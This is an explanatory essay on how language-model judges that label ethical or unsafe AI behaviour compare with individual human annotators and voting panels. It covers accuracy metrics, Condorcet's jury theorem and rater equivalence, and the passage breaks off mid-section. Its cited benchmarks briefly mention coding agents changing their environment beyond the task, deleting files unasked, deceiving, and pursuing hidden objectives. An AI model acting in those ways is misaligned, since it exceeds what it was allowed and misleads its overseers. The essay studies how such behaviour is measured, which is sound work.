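# What Beating the Average Human Annotator Licenses When Models Label Ethical Behaviour

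## What does it mean for a model to beat the average human annotator?

Data annotation means labelling texts, images or records of events according to written instructions, such as marking a comment as abusive or acceptable. Crowd workers paid by the item, trained research assistants and subject experts have long done this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it too, and they also label the behaviour of other models as harmful, dishonest or otherwise wrong. A model in that role is a *judge*, and the model whose behaviour it labels is the *judged model*. Researchers usually justify their trust in a judge by comparing it with people, and they often summarise the result by saying that the model matches or beats the average human annotator.

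Whether a model beats the average human annotator matters when its labels determine another system's score. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own. Ordinary software could detect some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting a file without being asked. For other kinds, they used a model as judge. It read the log of each run and the task's requirements and decided, for instance, whether the agent had changed its computing environment more than the task required, say by installing packages. Each agent's score was the percentage of its runs that were flagged. On code-writing tasks, the score was 0.17% for smolagents running GPT-5, 3.17% for OpenHands running the same model, and 9.83% for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attack success rates, refusal rates and overall safety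 scores for agents often come from the same procedure, as Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe in *AgentAuditor*.

Such a percentage depends on the judge as well as the agent. It falls if the judge misses violations and rises if the judge flags harmless installations as violations, even when the agent's behaviour is unchanged.

### From people's labels to a judge's score

To find out how often a judge errs, researchers have people label a sample of the same material, which takes some care to do well. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers sort segments of scientific abstracts into five classes. They admitted workers only after a tutorial video and a trial task, and posted the abstracts in four batches of 50. Between batches, they inspected the work of the people with the most suspicious statistics and barred those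 who were careless. Twenty people labeled each segment independently.

People labeling the same item often disagree, so researchers commonly use the majority vote as the *reference label*, the label treated as correct when scoring a labeler. In ethics, the word "correct" needs some caution. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and model judgments on ethical questions, uses the majority label of three annotators as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

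How researchers build the reference also changes the score. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports an audit in which pairs of annotators labeled 160 agent transcripts as safe or unsafe. The two annotators agreed on 128 transcripts, and the judge, GPT-5.4, matched them on 109 of those, or 85.2%. On each of the other 32, the judge necessarily matched one annotator and contradicted the other. Counting every annotator's label separately therefore gives 2 × 109 + 32 = 250 matches in 320 comparisons, or 78.1%, which is seven points lower even though the judge's labels are the same.

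Once there is a reference, scoring means sorting each item into one of four cells. The counts below come from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that carry a memory from task to task. A judge and a human annotator both labeled 855 responses that an agent gave without using its memory. Here "unsafe" corresponds to a *violation*, an item that belongs to the unethical class under the chosen standard.

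| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: violation | 79 | 4 | 83 |
| Human: no violation | 35 | 737 | 772 |
| Total | 114 | 741 | 855 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true violations that the labeler flags, here 79/83, or 95.2%. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves unflagged, here 737/772, or 95.5%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, 95.3%. Both rates are high, but 35 of the judge's 114 flags are false alarms, because acceptable responses outnumber violations by more than nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many errors. The judge's violation rate is 13.3%, compared with 9.7% for the human.

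Plain accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, can mislead badly when violations are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 89.5% to 84.7%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%. Balanced accuracy gives that judge 50% and ranks A (81%) above B (75%).

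### Three meanings of "average annotator"

A claim that a model beats people uses human labels in two ways. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) separates the evaluation panel, whose labels serve as the reference, from the benchmark panel, whose labels compete with the model's. The average annotator belongs on the benchmark side, and the term could mean at least three things.

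"The average human annotator" can mean the average of individual scores, where researchers score each person against the reference and take the mean. It can also mean a typical single person, either someone in the middle of the ranking or someone drawn at random. Or it can mean the combined judgment of a group, where researchers merge the people's labels for each item into one label, usually by a vote, and score only the merged labels. The phrase "the human average" could describe either the mean of individual scores or the score of the merged labels.

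Suppose a panel of five people has balanced accuracies of 90%, 88%, 86%, 60% and 56%. The mean is 76%, so a model at 80% beats the mean but does worse than three of the five, including the median annotator at 86%. Two careless annotators have pulled the mean down. The panel's majority vote may well be more accurate than any of its members, but that depends on whether they err on the same items, which can't be determined from their individual accuracies.

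Published claims usually concern the mean or the typical person. Luo and colleagues call their judge of agent transcripts "human-level", which they define as the average performance of a single human annotator. Their experts labeled 50 records from each of six datasets without discussion, and the human accuracy for each dataset is the average of the experts' individual scores. On R-Judge, the judge's accuracy was 96.1% and the experts' average was 95.7%. That 0.4-point gap is smaller than the two points that one record is worth in an individual expert's score. The judge was slightly behind on ASSEBench-Security, 93.2% to 94.3%, and clearly behind on AgentSafetyBench, 89.1% to 93.3%. The judge is therefore "human-level" on some of the datasets, in the sense that it matches experts scored individually.

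The best-known result for moral content has the same form. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) found that leading models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators. Their human baseline is the average performance across all annotators.

Beating the average annotator is a smaller achievement than "human-level" suggests. The term sounds like the level people reach when they do the job properly, which for labeling usually means having several people vote. The same confusion occurs in technical papers. *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that mixes images and text, had seven experts complete the tasks independently and uses their mean score as the human baseline, which it describes as "an empirical upper bound for model comparison". Unless all seven experts scored the same, at least one scored above the mean, so it can't be an upper bound on human performance. Their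 combined answers may have scored higher still.

### How the claim arose

The claim took its current form in March 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They gave ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant to the topic and what stance it took. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the workers' price.

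"Accuracy" there meant agreement with trained research assistants, measured only on texts where both assistants had given the same label. Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, two per text, and did not combine the workers' labels. They also reported that pairs of labels agreed 56% of the time for crowd workers, 79% for the trained assistants and 91% to 97% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figures compare one model with itself on repeated runs, so they measure whether its labels are consistent, not whether they are correct.

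He and colleagues objected that this study and others like it had tested individual workers, whom no careful dataset builder relies on alone. They argued that a model should be compared with the whole process, including the monitoring and the vote. Li had already compared models with both single and combined crowd labels in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024), but the datasets were from 2008 and 2017 and could have been in the models' training data. He and colleagues therefore ran the process described above on abstracts from 2022 or later, collected 127,080 labels, and tried eight ways of combining them. The best combination reached 81.5% accuracy, while GPT-4 reached 83.6%.

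The model still won, but by only two points. We can't attribute the drop from 25 points to two to combining labels alone, since the task, the model and the care taken over the workers also differed. When He and colleagues combined GPT-4's labels with the crowd's, accuracy rose to 87.5% with the best method. The crowd was less accurate overall but better than GPT-4 at recognising one of the five classes, so its labels were still useful.

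More recently, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question the use of human labels as the reference in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students (themselves). Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the students less often. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that divided the students, which the researchers take as a sign that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. They see little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coders on quality alone, and they reject the presumption that the human label is right whenever a person and a model differ.

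This result is much stronger than the one from 2023 because its human annotators were trained and paying attention. But it concerns political texts, and its central comparison is still between a model and one person at a time.

### Four uses of a label

Whether that matters depends on what the label is for.

If a research team wants a model to replace one annotator on an otherwise human panel, the right evidence is a comparison with individual annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for this comparison. It removes each person in turn and checks whether the model or the removed person agrees better with the remaining annotators. The procedure needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 labeled items.

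Replacing the whole panel is a bigger step, and to justify it the model must be compared with the panel's combined label. This requires more people than researchers usually hire. If the panel's vote is also the reference, the panel automatically scores 100%, so a fair comparison needs separate evidence of who was right, either from other people or from a later check.

When the aim is to estimate a violation rate, as in the coding-agent study, the comparison with people is irrelevant. The user needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the kind of transcript being labelled, because the measured rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of acceptable items. For the two judges that Collot and colleagues describe, the true rate was 8.3%. Judge A, which had the better balanced accuracy, flagged 19.6% of responses, and Judge B flagged 11.6%. Neither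 figure is usable without correction, but Judge B's is closer to the true rate.

Judge A is again the better choice for ranking models. If a judge has the same error rates on every model it scores, its false alarms add a similar amount to every score, and the true difference between two models is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. A true gap of ten points would show up as about six points under Judge A and about five under Judge B, so A makes the difference easier to detect. This is why Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy.

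The condition about equal error rates is hard to meet, though. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge and human annotator also labeled 855 responses that the agent gave with its memory switched on. The judge's false alarms rose from 35 to 112, and its specificity fell from 95.5% to 83.5%. Memory raised the violation rate by 11 points according to the human's labels (from 9.7% to 20.7%) and by 20 points according to the judge's (from 13.3% to 33.6%).

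## How do models compare with individual people at labeling moral content?

In the largest direct comparison, Skorski and Landowska claim that leading models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators. The task was to detect moral language using Moral Foundations Theory, a framework from psychology that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. For each text and each pair, the labeler decides whether the text expresses a value of that kind. A post telling people to respect their elders counts under authority, whether or not the advice is sound.

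The more than 250,000 human labels came from three existing collections. Twenty-three trained annotators had labeled 33,686 tweets, six trained coders had labeled 17,885 Reddit comments, and 654 crowd workers had labeled 54,867 passages from news articles. Skorski and Landowska gave the same texts to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all leading models at the time.

The researchers had no answer key, so they estimated one with a latent class model. This statistical model uses the pattern of agreement among labelers to estimate the likely true labels and each labeler's error rates together, under certain assumptions about how labelers err. The researchers included each language model as one extra labeler.

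By that reference, people missed 52.7% of the texts that expressed a given foundation, and the models missed 19.4%. People raised false alarms on 10.1% of the texts that did not express it, and the models on 16.1%. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 82% for the models and 69% for people. The models' lead comes entirely from higher sensitivity, since their specificity is lower.

### What the top-25% figure hides

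The overall averages mix trained coders with crowd workers. Averaging the published rates over the five foundations and three models, one collection at a time, shows how much that matters:

| Collection and annotators | Missed by people | Missed by models | False alarms by people | False alarms by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 6 trained coders | 49.5% | 15.5% | 5.8% | 17.1% |
| Twitter, 23 trained annotators | 50.6% | 18.2% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
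| News, 654 crowd workers | 58.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

The models missed far less moral content than people did in every collection. They raised fewer false alarms only when compared with the crowd annotators in the news collection. Trained annotators raised between a third and a half as many false alarms as the models did. The news collection also has the weakest reference labels, with only about 1.3 labels per passage, so the statistical model has little agreement between annotators to learn from.

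The models' ranking also varies by question. Skorski and Landowska scored the three models on each of the five foundations in three collections, and 38 of the 45 placings are at the 75th percentile or above. The exceptions are all in fairness and care. They also scored a combined category, "any moral content", which applies when a text expresses at least one foundation. The models did much worse in this category on Twitter and Reddit. On Twitter they placed between the 42nd and 54th percentiles. On Reddit, Claude placed at the 57th and the other two at the 14th, and all three had a lower balanced accuracy than the coders' average of 75%. The models placed near the top on news, but Skorski and Landowska call the combined category unreliable there because that collection records only positive labels.

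These percentiles are coarse, especially for Reddit, where six coders and one model make seven places and every reported percentile is a multiple of one seventh. The 14th percentile therefore appears to mean last of seven, and the 57th means that three of the six coders did better. Moving one place changes a model's percentile by about 14 points on Reddit and about four on Twitter.

A likely reason the models did poorly on "any moral content" is that false alarms add up across categories. Claude's false-alarm rates on Reddit ranged from 9.5% to 27.2% across the five foundations. If those errors were independent, Claude would flag 63% of texts with no moral content for at least one foundation, while the average coder would flag 26%. Errors on the same text are probably correlated, so the real figures should be lower, but combining the categories would still hurt the models more than the coders.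 This matters for safety scores because a judge often must decide whether a transcript contains any violation from a list.

It is also unclear whether people really miss half of the moral content. Skorski and Landowska had a domain expert review posts where the models found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the models' labels in most cases. This is some evidence that people miss content, but it comes from one expert, and they report no matching check on posts where people found more than the models.

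The instructions also differed. The Twitter annotators were trained to balance weak signals against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", while the models' short prompt had no such warning. In one post that no annotator flagged, the writer asks whether Macron "should dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude marked it for care, fairness and authority, citing concern for people living under a dictator. The annotators may have missed a moral signal or declined to speculate. In an earlier study, the same researchers counted a text as moral if at least one annotator flagged it, and by that rule the models' sensitivity was lower than expected. So how much less often the models miss moral content than people do depends on how the reference labels treat disagreement among annotators.

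### Against trained people

Other studies of moral language report how much annotators agree with each other, called *inter-annotator agreement*, and compare it with how much a model agrees with people. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In an early example, *EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024), five student researchers went through several rounds of training and discussion, then marked the events in news articles on which the writer passed moral judgment. Pairs of students agreed with an average kappa of 0.53, while GPT-4 reached 0.47 with the students. The gap was wider when the task was to choose among ten moral categories, with 0.72 between students and 0.55 for GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows how far training can raise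 agreement among human annotators.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studied a subtler target, whether a text moralizes, which it defines as invoking a moral value to justify a demand. Complaining that women earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality counts as moralizing, because it implies that someone should fix this, but describing a research project on child poverty does not. Three experts from the project, two student assistants and five models labeled 150 German passages. They all worked from the same detailed instructions, which removes one of the doubts about the larger study.

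Pairs of experts agreed with each other most, and the models agreed among themselves about as well as people did overall. But the groups flagged very different shares of the passages. The students flagged 23% to 24%, the experts 38% on average and the models 59%. The corpus's own labels, which the team had settled over several rounds of review, flagged 73 of the 150 passages, or 49%. Compared with those labels, both the students and the experts flagged too few passages, and the models flagged too many.

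Becker and colleagues also examined the causes of the models' errors, this time using the majority vote of the five people as the reference. Many false alarms came from neutral uses of words such as "duty" and "responsibility", and others from passages that lacked context or could reasonably be labeled either way. Most misses were demands that the writer only implied. The models seem to rely heavily on vocabulary, which helps them find moral language but also leads them to mistake plain reporting for it.

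### Judging conduct is a different task

Skill at detecting moral language is weak evidence of skill at judging conduct, because the first task is to decide what a text expresses and the second is to decide whether an act breaks a standard. The text describing an act may contain no moral words. For example, an agent's log can record the theft of a customer list as a series of file operations, while a proper refusal may be full of language about harm and duty.

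Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) show in *TenetBench* how much a verdict on conduct depends on the standard. Their judge decides whether a model's answer breaches a clause in a professional code of ethics, such as one for notaries or school psychologists. They took 300 answers that the judge had found in breach and, without changing the answers, replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge then changed its verdict to "not violated" for 91% of them.

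In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, people and models judged 500 short written scenarios, deciding, for instance, whether an act was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. Three leading models matched the majority of three annotators on 88.3% to 88.9% of scenarios, and pairs of annotators matched each other on 88.1%.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 88.1% is how often two annotators agree with each other and 88.9% is how often the model matches the majority label. With three annotators and two possible labels, a pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that all three agreed on about 82% of items and split two to one on the other 18%. The model could then agree with a single annotator, on average, on anywhere from 83% of items, if all its mismatches with the majority are on unanimous items, to 90%, if they are all on split ones. Because that range includes 88.1%, the published figures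 can't show whether the model agrees with a person better than another person does.

Anichkov and colleagues warn about the same problem in their own results. Three qualified specialists rated 1,860 answers, and an adjudicator settled the cases they left open. On whether an answer broke the clause, the model judge's chance-corrected agreement with the adjudicated label was about 0.92, while agreement between pairs of specialists ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. We would expect the judge's figure to be higher, because an adjudicated label is less noisy than one person's.

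On 660 answers to legitimate requests, the violation rate was 12.3% in the judge's labels and 13.6% in the adjudicated labels, but about 21% when each specialist's rating is counted separately. The individual specialists, rather than the judge, flagged too many violations.

### Judge against person, person against person

A fair comparison with individuals requires knowing how often the judge agrees with each person and how often those people agree with each other. Three studies from 2026 allow this comparison for model behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check model responses against a rubric of violations, with two people per response. The audit in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* reports both figures directly. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people who work on agent safety checked agents' transcripts against a safety criterion written for each case. They agreed on 210 of 216 transcripts,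 and the judge disagreed with them on eight of those 210. If each of the six transcripts they split on counts as one match, the judge agreed with individuals in 410 of 432 comparisons.

| Study | Items | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 transcripts | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 transcripts | 97.2% | 94.9% |

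In each case the judge is about two points behind. The samples are too small for any one of these gaps to mean much, and the judges seem to have agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Agreement varies much more between studies than between judges and people, perhaps because a criterion written for one case leaves less to interpret than a general label of "unsafe".

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a contrary result. Three people and two model judges rated the severity of safety failures in 80 samples from 1 to 5. For models' reasoning, the judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.80, while people's scores correlated with one another's at 0.74. For final responses, the figures were 0.82 and 0.78. This is a real but limited advantage for the judges, because correlation ignores a constant shift. A judge that rated every sample one point too severe would have the same correlation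 but would label far too many samples as violations.

### Wrongdoing that has not happened yet

The models seem to have an even bigger lead in *PreAct-Bench* (2026). Its 1,000 trajectories are lists of an agent's steps in settings such as university admissions and cybersecurity. They come in pairs, one honest and one in which each early step looks defensible but serves a hidden objective. The labeler sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must say where they are heading. Annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.464 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini's labels was 0.624.

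However, GPT-5-mini's labels come from the process in which it generated the trajectories. They record the ending each trajectory was written to have, so they work as an answer key. Any good answer key would produce the same ordering. If two people are each right on 90% of items and err independently, each agrees with the key on 90%, but they agree with each other on only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The 0.624 shows that people could often work out the intended ending, not that a model judged conduct better than they did.

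People did better than models when both made the same prediction from the same partial trajectories. People had an F1 score of 0.907, compared with 0.852 for GPT-5-mini and 0.815 for GPT-5.4. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3, which raised the human score. On complete trajectories, where the unethical act was visible, GPT-5-mini did better than people, scoring at least 0.975 in every domain while people scored between 0.76 and 0.86.

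The errors also differ from those in the studies of moral language. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical trajectories and raised almost no false alarms. The researchers read the reasoning of some smaller models and found that they commonly missed cases because they relied on formal procedure or checked each step separately without assessing what the steps added up to.

### What "human-level" judges had to work with

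The judge that Luo and colleagues call human-level used a memory of 24 cases, each with its correct label and a written explanation. For each record, the system retrieved the three most similar cases. With this memory, the model, Gemini 2.0, scored just above the experts' average on the R-Judge dataset. Without it, the model scored 81.2%, more than 14 points below that average. Giving the model examples was reasonable, since the experts had training and ten reference examples of their own. But someone who prompts the model without the memory shouldn't expect the same result.

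Many recent validations don't report how well individual people do. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety verdicts on 269 of 300 interactions (89.7%), but a single person might have done better or worse. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.92 between its deception judge and the majority of human annotators, after excluding items people had labeled unclear. On a separate sample of 600 responses, the same judge's agreement with three other models ranged from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63, and it flagged more deception than the stricter ones. These responses have no ground truth, so nobody can say which model had the right threshold.

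A model's scores can also match people's even when they disagree about what went wrong. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 50 recruited raters scored models' behaviour in test scenarios, and Claude's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.84. Claude and the raters also marked which of the listed problematic behaviours had occurred, but on this task Claude's F1 against the human majority was 0.11. Claude might be good enough for ranking the models, but it would be of little use for identifying which problematic behaviours they showed.

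### Where models beat individuals

Models outperform both trained coders and crowd workers most clearly at finding moral language that people miss. In the moral-foundations data, the crowd workers who labeled news are the only group that models beat on both missed moral language and false alarms. Compared with trained coders, models find more moral language but also flag more where there is none. A model's high percentile among annotators may therefore depend as much on the annotators as on the model.

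Models label conduct best when the wrongdoing is easy to see. With a clear criterion and a complete record, they come close to a typical person and sometimes do better, but people did better when they had to infer a purpose from steps that each looked innocent. Models' errors on conduct also don't lean the same way as their errors on moral language. GPT-5.4 missed violations in partial trajectories, and the judge of professional ethics flagged fewer harmless requests than individual specialists did, so a safety team can't assume that its judge will err on the side of caution.

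## Why can a model beat the typical person and still lose to three people?

Suppose each person in a pool correctly labels 75% of violations and 75% of acceptable items, and their mistakes are independent. A model that labels 80% of items correctly beats every person in the pool. But if any three of them label each item and the majority decides, their combined label is right on 84.4% of items, which is better than the model. With five people, it is right on 89.6%.

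The 84.4% comes from adding up the ways a majority of three can be right. All three people are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of items. A particular pair is right while the third person is wrong on 0.75² × 0.25 = 14.1% of items, and there are three possible pairs, which adds another 42.2%. If p is each person's accuracy, the majority's accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p) for three people and p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² for five.

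The gain from using three people instead of one comes entirely from items on which all three agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) treats the winning margin as evidence. A majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where p is each person's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the three people agree on 44% of items, and their vote is right on 96.4% of those. On the rest, the 2–1 vote is right only 75% of the time, no better than one person alone.

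On the split items, the model is more accurate, at 80%, than the panel's majority. If its errors are also independent of the people's, a team could keep the unanimous labels and use the model's labels for the rest. The combined labels would be right on 87.2% of items, which is better than the panel alone, even though the model by itself is less accurate than the panel.

### Condorcet's conditions

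The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that every voter is right with the same probability, that this probability is above one half, and that voters err independently. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the panel grows from one odd size to the next. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter. For example, if three people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

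*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors than majority voting, as long as both answers are equally likely beforehand. This condition often fails in safety work, because violations are usually rare. If 10% of items are violations, a 2–1 vote for "violation" is right only 25% of the time in the running example, because acceptable items are so much more common that they receive most of these votes.

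Overall accuracy above 50% isn't always enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a version for courts in which each judge must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For labeling, this means sensitivity and specificity must both exceed 50%.

In Skorski and Landowska's data on moral language, the annotators' average sensitivity was just below 50%, at 47.3%, and their average specificity was 89.9%. If every annotator had those rates and erred independently, a majority vote of three would have a sensitivity of 46.0% and a specificity of 97.1%. Balanced accuracy would rise only from 69% to 72%, well below the models' 82%. If there were five annotators and two flags were enough, sensitivity would be 77.7% and specificity 91.7%, giving a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is higher than the models'.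 Whether the models beat a panel on this task therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the number of people.

### When people err together

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. Annotators who never talk to each other may still make the same mistakes, because they read the same instructions and the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls these common causes and warns that voters who don't influence one another may still not be statistically independent.

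To see how much this costs, let items differ in difficulty. On each item, some share π of people would give the right label, and a panel of three drawn at random has a correct majority with probability 3π² − 2π³. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock-trading signals, averages this expression over items by assuming that π follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The spread of the curve sets the correlation between two people's errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that everyone errs on the same items. With individual accuracy fixed at 75%, the results are:

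| Correlation between errors | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

At a correlation of 0.2, three people only tie with the model. Adding more people also stops helping much. On one item in eight, most of the pool would give the wrong label, so even a very large panel could not exceed 87.5% accuracy.

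These figures depend on the assumed curve. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews work on correlated votes, including Kaniovski's finding that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how accurate the majority is. For three people at 75% with a correlation of 0.2, the majority could be right on anywhere from 70% to 90% of items. It is near 70% when mistakes tend to come in pairs, because two wrong votes make the majority wrong, and near 90% when all three people fail together on a few items and make only isolated mistakes elsewhere.

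Li's *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* shows this in real data. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, ChatGPT was right on 85.9% of items, which beat the mean crowd worker (83.7%) but lost to the majority vote of ten workers (91.9%). If ten workers with 83.7% accuracy had made independent errors, their vote would have been right on about 99% of items, so shared errors, including those on items that most people find hard, probably removed much of the potential gain from voting.

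A majority vote of workers doesn't always beat the model. ChatGPT beat the mean worker on all seven of Li's datasets and the majority vote on four. In a quiz on Chinese vocabulary, the mean worker scored 37.4%, the majority vote 62.5% and ChatGPT 95.8%. Voting helped a great deal, but too few workers knew the answers for the vote to match ChatGPT.

The way people work can also create shared errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a third person labels an item only if the first two disagree. With independent errors, this gives the same labels as a full vote of three and needs an average of 2.4 labels per item in the running example. The paper also covers people whose decisions depend on the first person's. If the second and third people copied the first person's answer a fifth of the time and otherwise judged alone, accuracy would fall from 84.4% to 81%.

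Training can have a similar effect. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI assistance during training became more accurate individually, but they shared more errors than those who had it only while doing the task, which limits how much voting can improve accuracy. Annotators who learn a safety rubric from the same model's examples could also come to share errors.

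### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

When raters give scores, such as severity from 1 to 5, researchers usually average them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of that average. If r is the correlation between two single raters' scores, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If raters are interchangeable, each score consists of a part that all raters share, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and a part specific to the rater, which accounts for the other 1 − r. Averaging k raters' scores leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by k. The shared part's fraction of the average's variance is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

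In the running example, if half the items are violations, two people's labels correlate at 0.25. Averaging three people's labels then gives a reliability of 0.50, and averaging five people's gives 0.63.

The formula can also estimate how many people a model judge was equivalent to in an earlier result. In *Chain of Risk*, people's severity scores for models' reasoning correlated with one another at 0.74, while the model judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.80. The average of k people's scores should correlate with one further person's at √(r × R). For r = 0.74, this gives 0.79 for two people and 0.81 for three, so a judge was equivalent to the average of slightly more than two people. For final responses, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.82, so a judge was equivalent to slightly fewer than two. These estimates assume that the published figures are correlations between single raters.

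A reliable average can still be inaccurate, because averaging preserves any error that all the raters share. If every rater is too lenient towards polite refusals, the average will be too lenient as well.

### How many people is a model worth?

Resnick and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general measure called *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of people whose combined labels score as well as a model's. To find it, they set aside some people's labels for scoring and form panels of different sizes from the rest. They plot the average score for each panel size, which gives a *power curve*, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

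Suppose that in the running example the score is how often a panel or model agrees with one further person, who is right 75% of the time. A panel with accuracy m agrees with that person with probability 0.75m + 0.25(1 − m). One person scores 62.5%, three score 67.2%, five score 69.8%, and even a perfect panel would score only 75%. Two people score the same as one if a coin toss settles their ties. The model scores 65.0%, about halfway between two people and three, so its rater equivalence is 2.5, which corresponds to a panel with three people on about half the items and two on the rest.

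Resnick and colleagues' main case study used 23,179 Wikipedia comments, each labeled by 10 to 20 people as a personal attack or not. A classifier built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had estimated the probability that a person would call each comment an attack. Its rater equivalence, the number of people whose combined labels would score as well as the classifier, was 4.24 with the original probabilities and 7.63 after recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match how often people actually apply the label. The second figure has a wide margin of error because the power curve, which shows how the combined score rises as people are added, is nearly flat there, so a small change in the classifier's score moves the answer by several people. The classifier's developers had estimated that it was equivalent to between three and five people, but they scored it against the majority label of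 ten people and used a sample with extra comments from blocked users.

A high rater equivalence can also mean that the researchers combined the people's labels badly. Suppose that in the running example a panel of three flags an item only when all three people flag it. The panel's sensitivity is then 42.2%, its specificity 98.4% and its balanced accuracy 70.3%. The model, at 80%, now beats the panel, but only because the rule for combining the labels has changed.

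In Li's data on sentence pairs, the workers' labels scored 91.9% when combined by majority vote but 80.1% when combined by a latent class model that estimated each worker's error rates. ChatGPT scored 85.9%, so whether it beats the crowd depends on how the workers' labels are combined.

Resnick and colleagues found an even larger effect with images from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down. They tested how well the votes predicted which of two images people would prefer. The votes were equivalent to 2.39 people when the researchers combined labels with their own method, but to 11.41 when they used the raw share of labels as a probability.

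The raw share performs badly because it is overconfident. If all three people call an item a violation, the raw share is 100%, but in the running example, where half the items are violations, the chance that a fourth person agrees is only 73%. The scoring rule, cross-entropy, penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred, so a confident mistake receives a very large penalty. The better method's prediction is how often the next person agreed on other items with the same pattern of labels. Resnick and colleagues prove that with enough items, no other combination of the panel's labels scores better under this rule.

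### Winning by being predictable

Rater equivalence depends on comparing like with like, and two common mistakes can distort a comparison in opposite directions. The first flatters the model.

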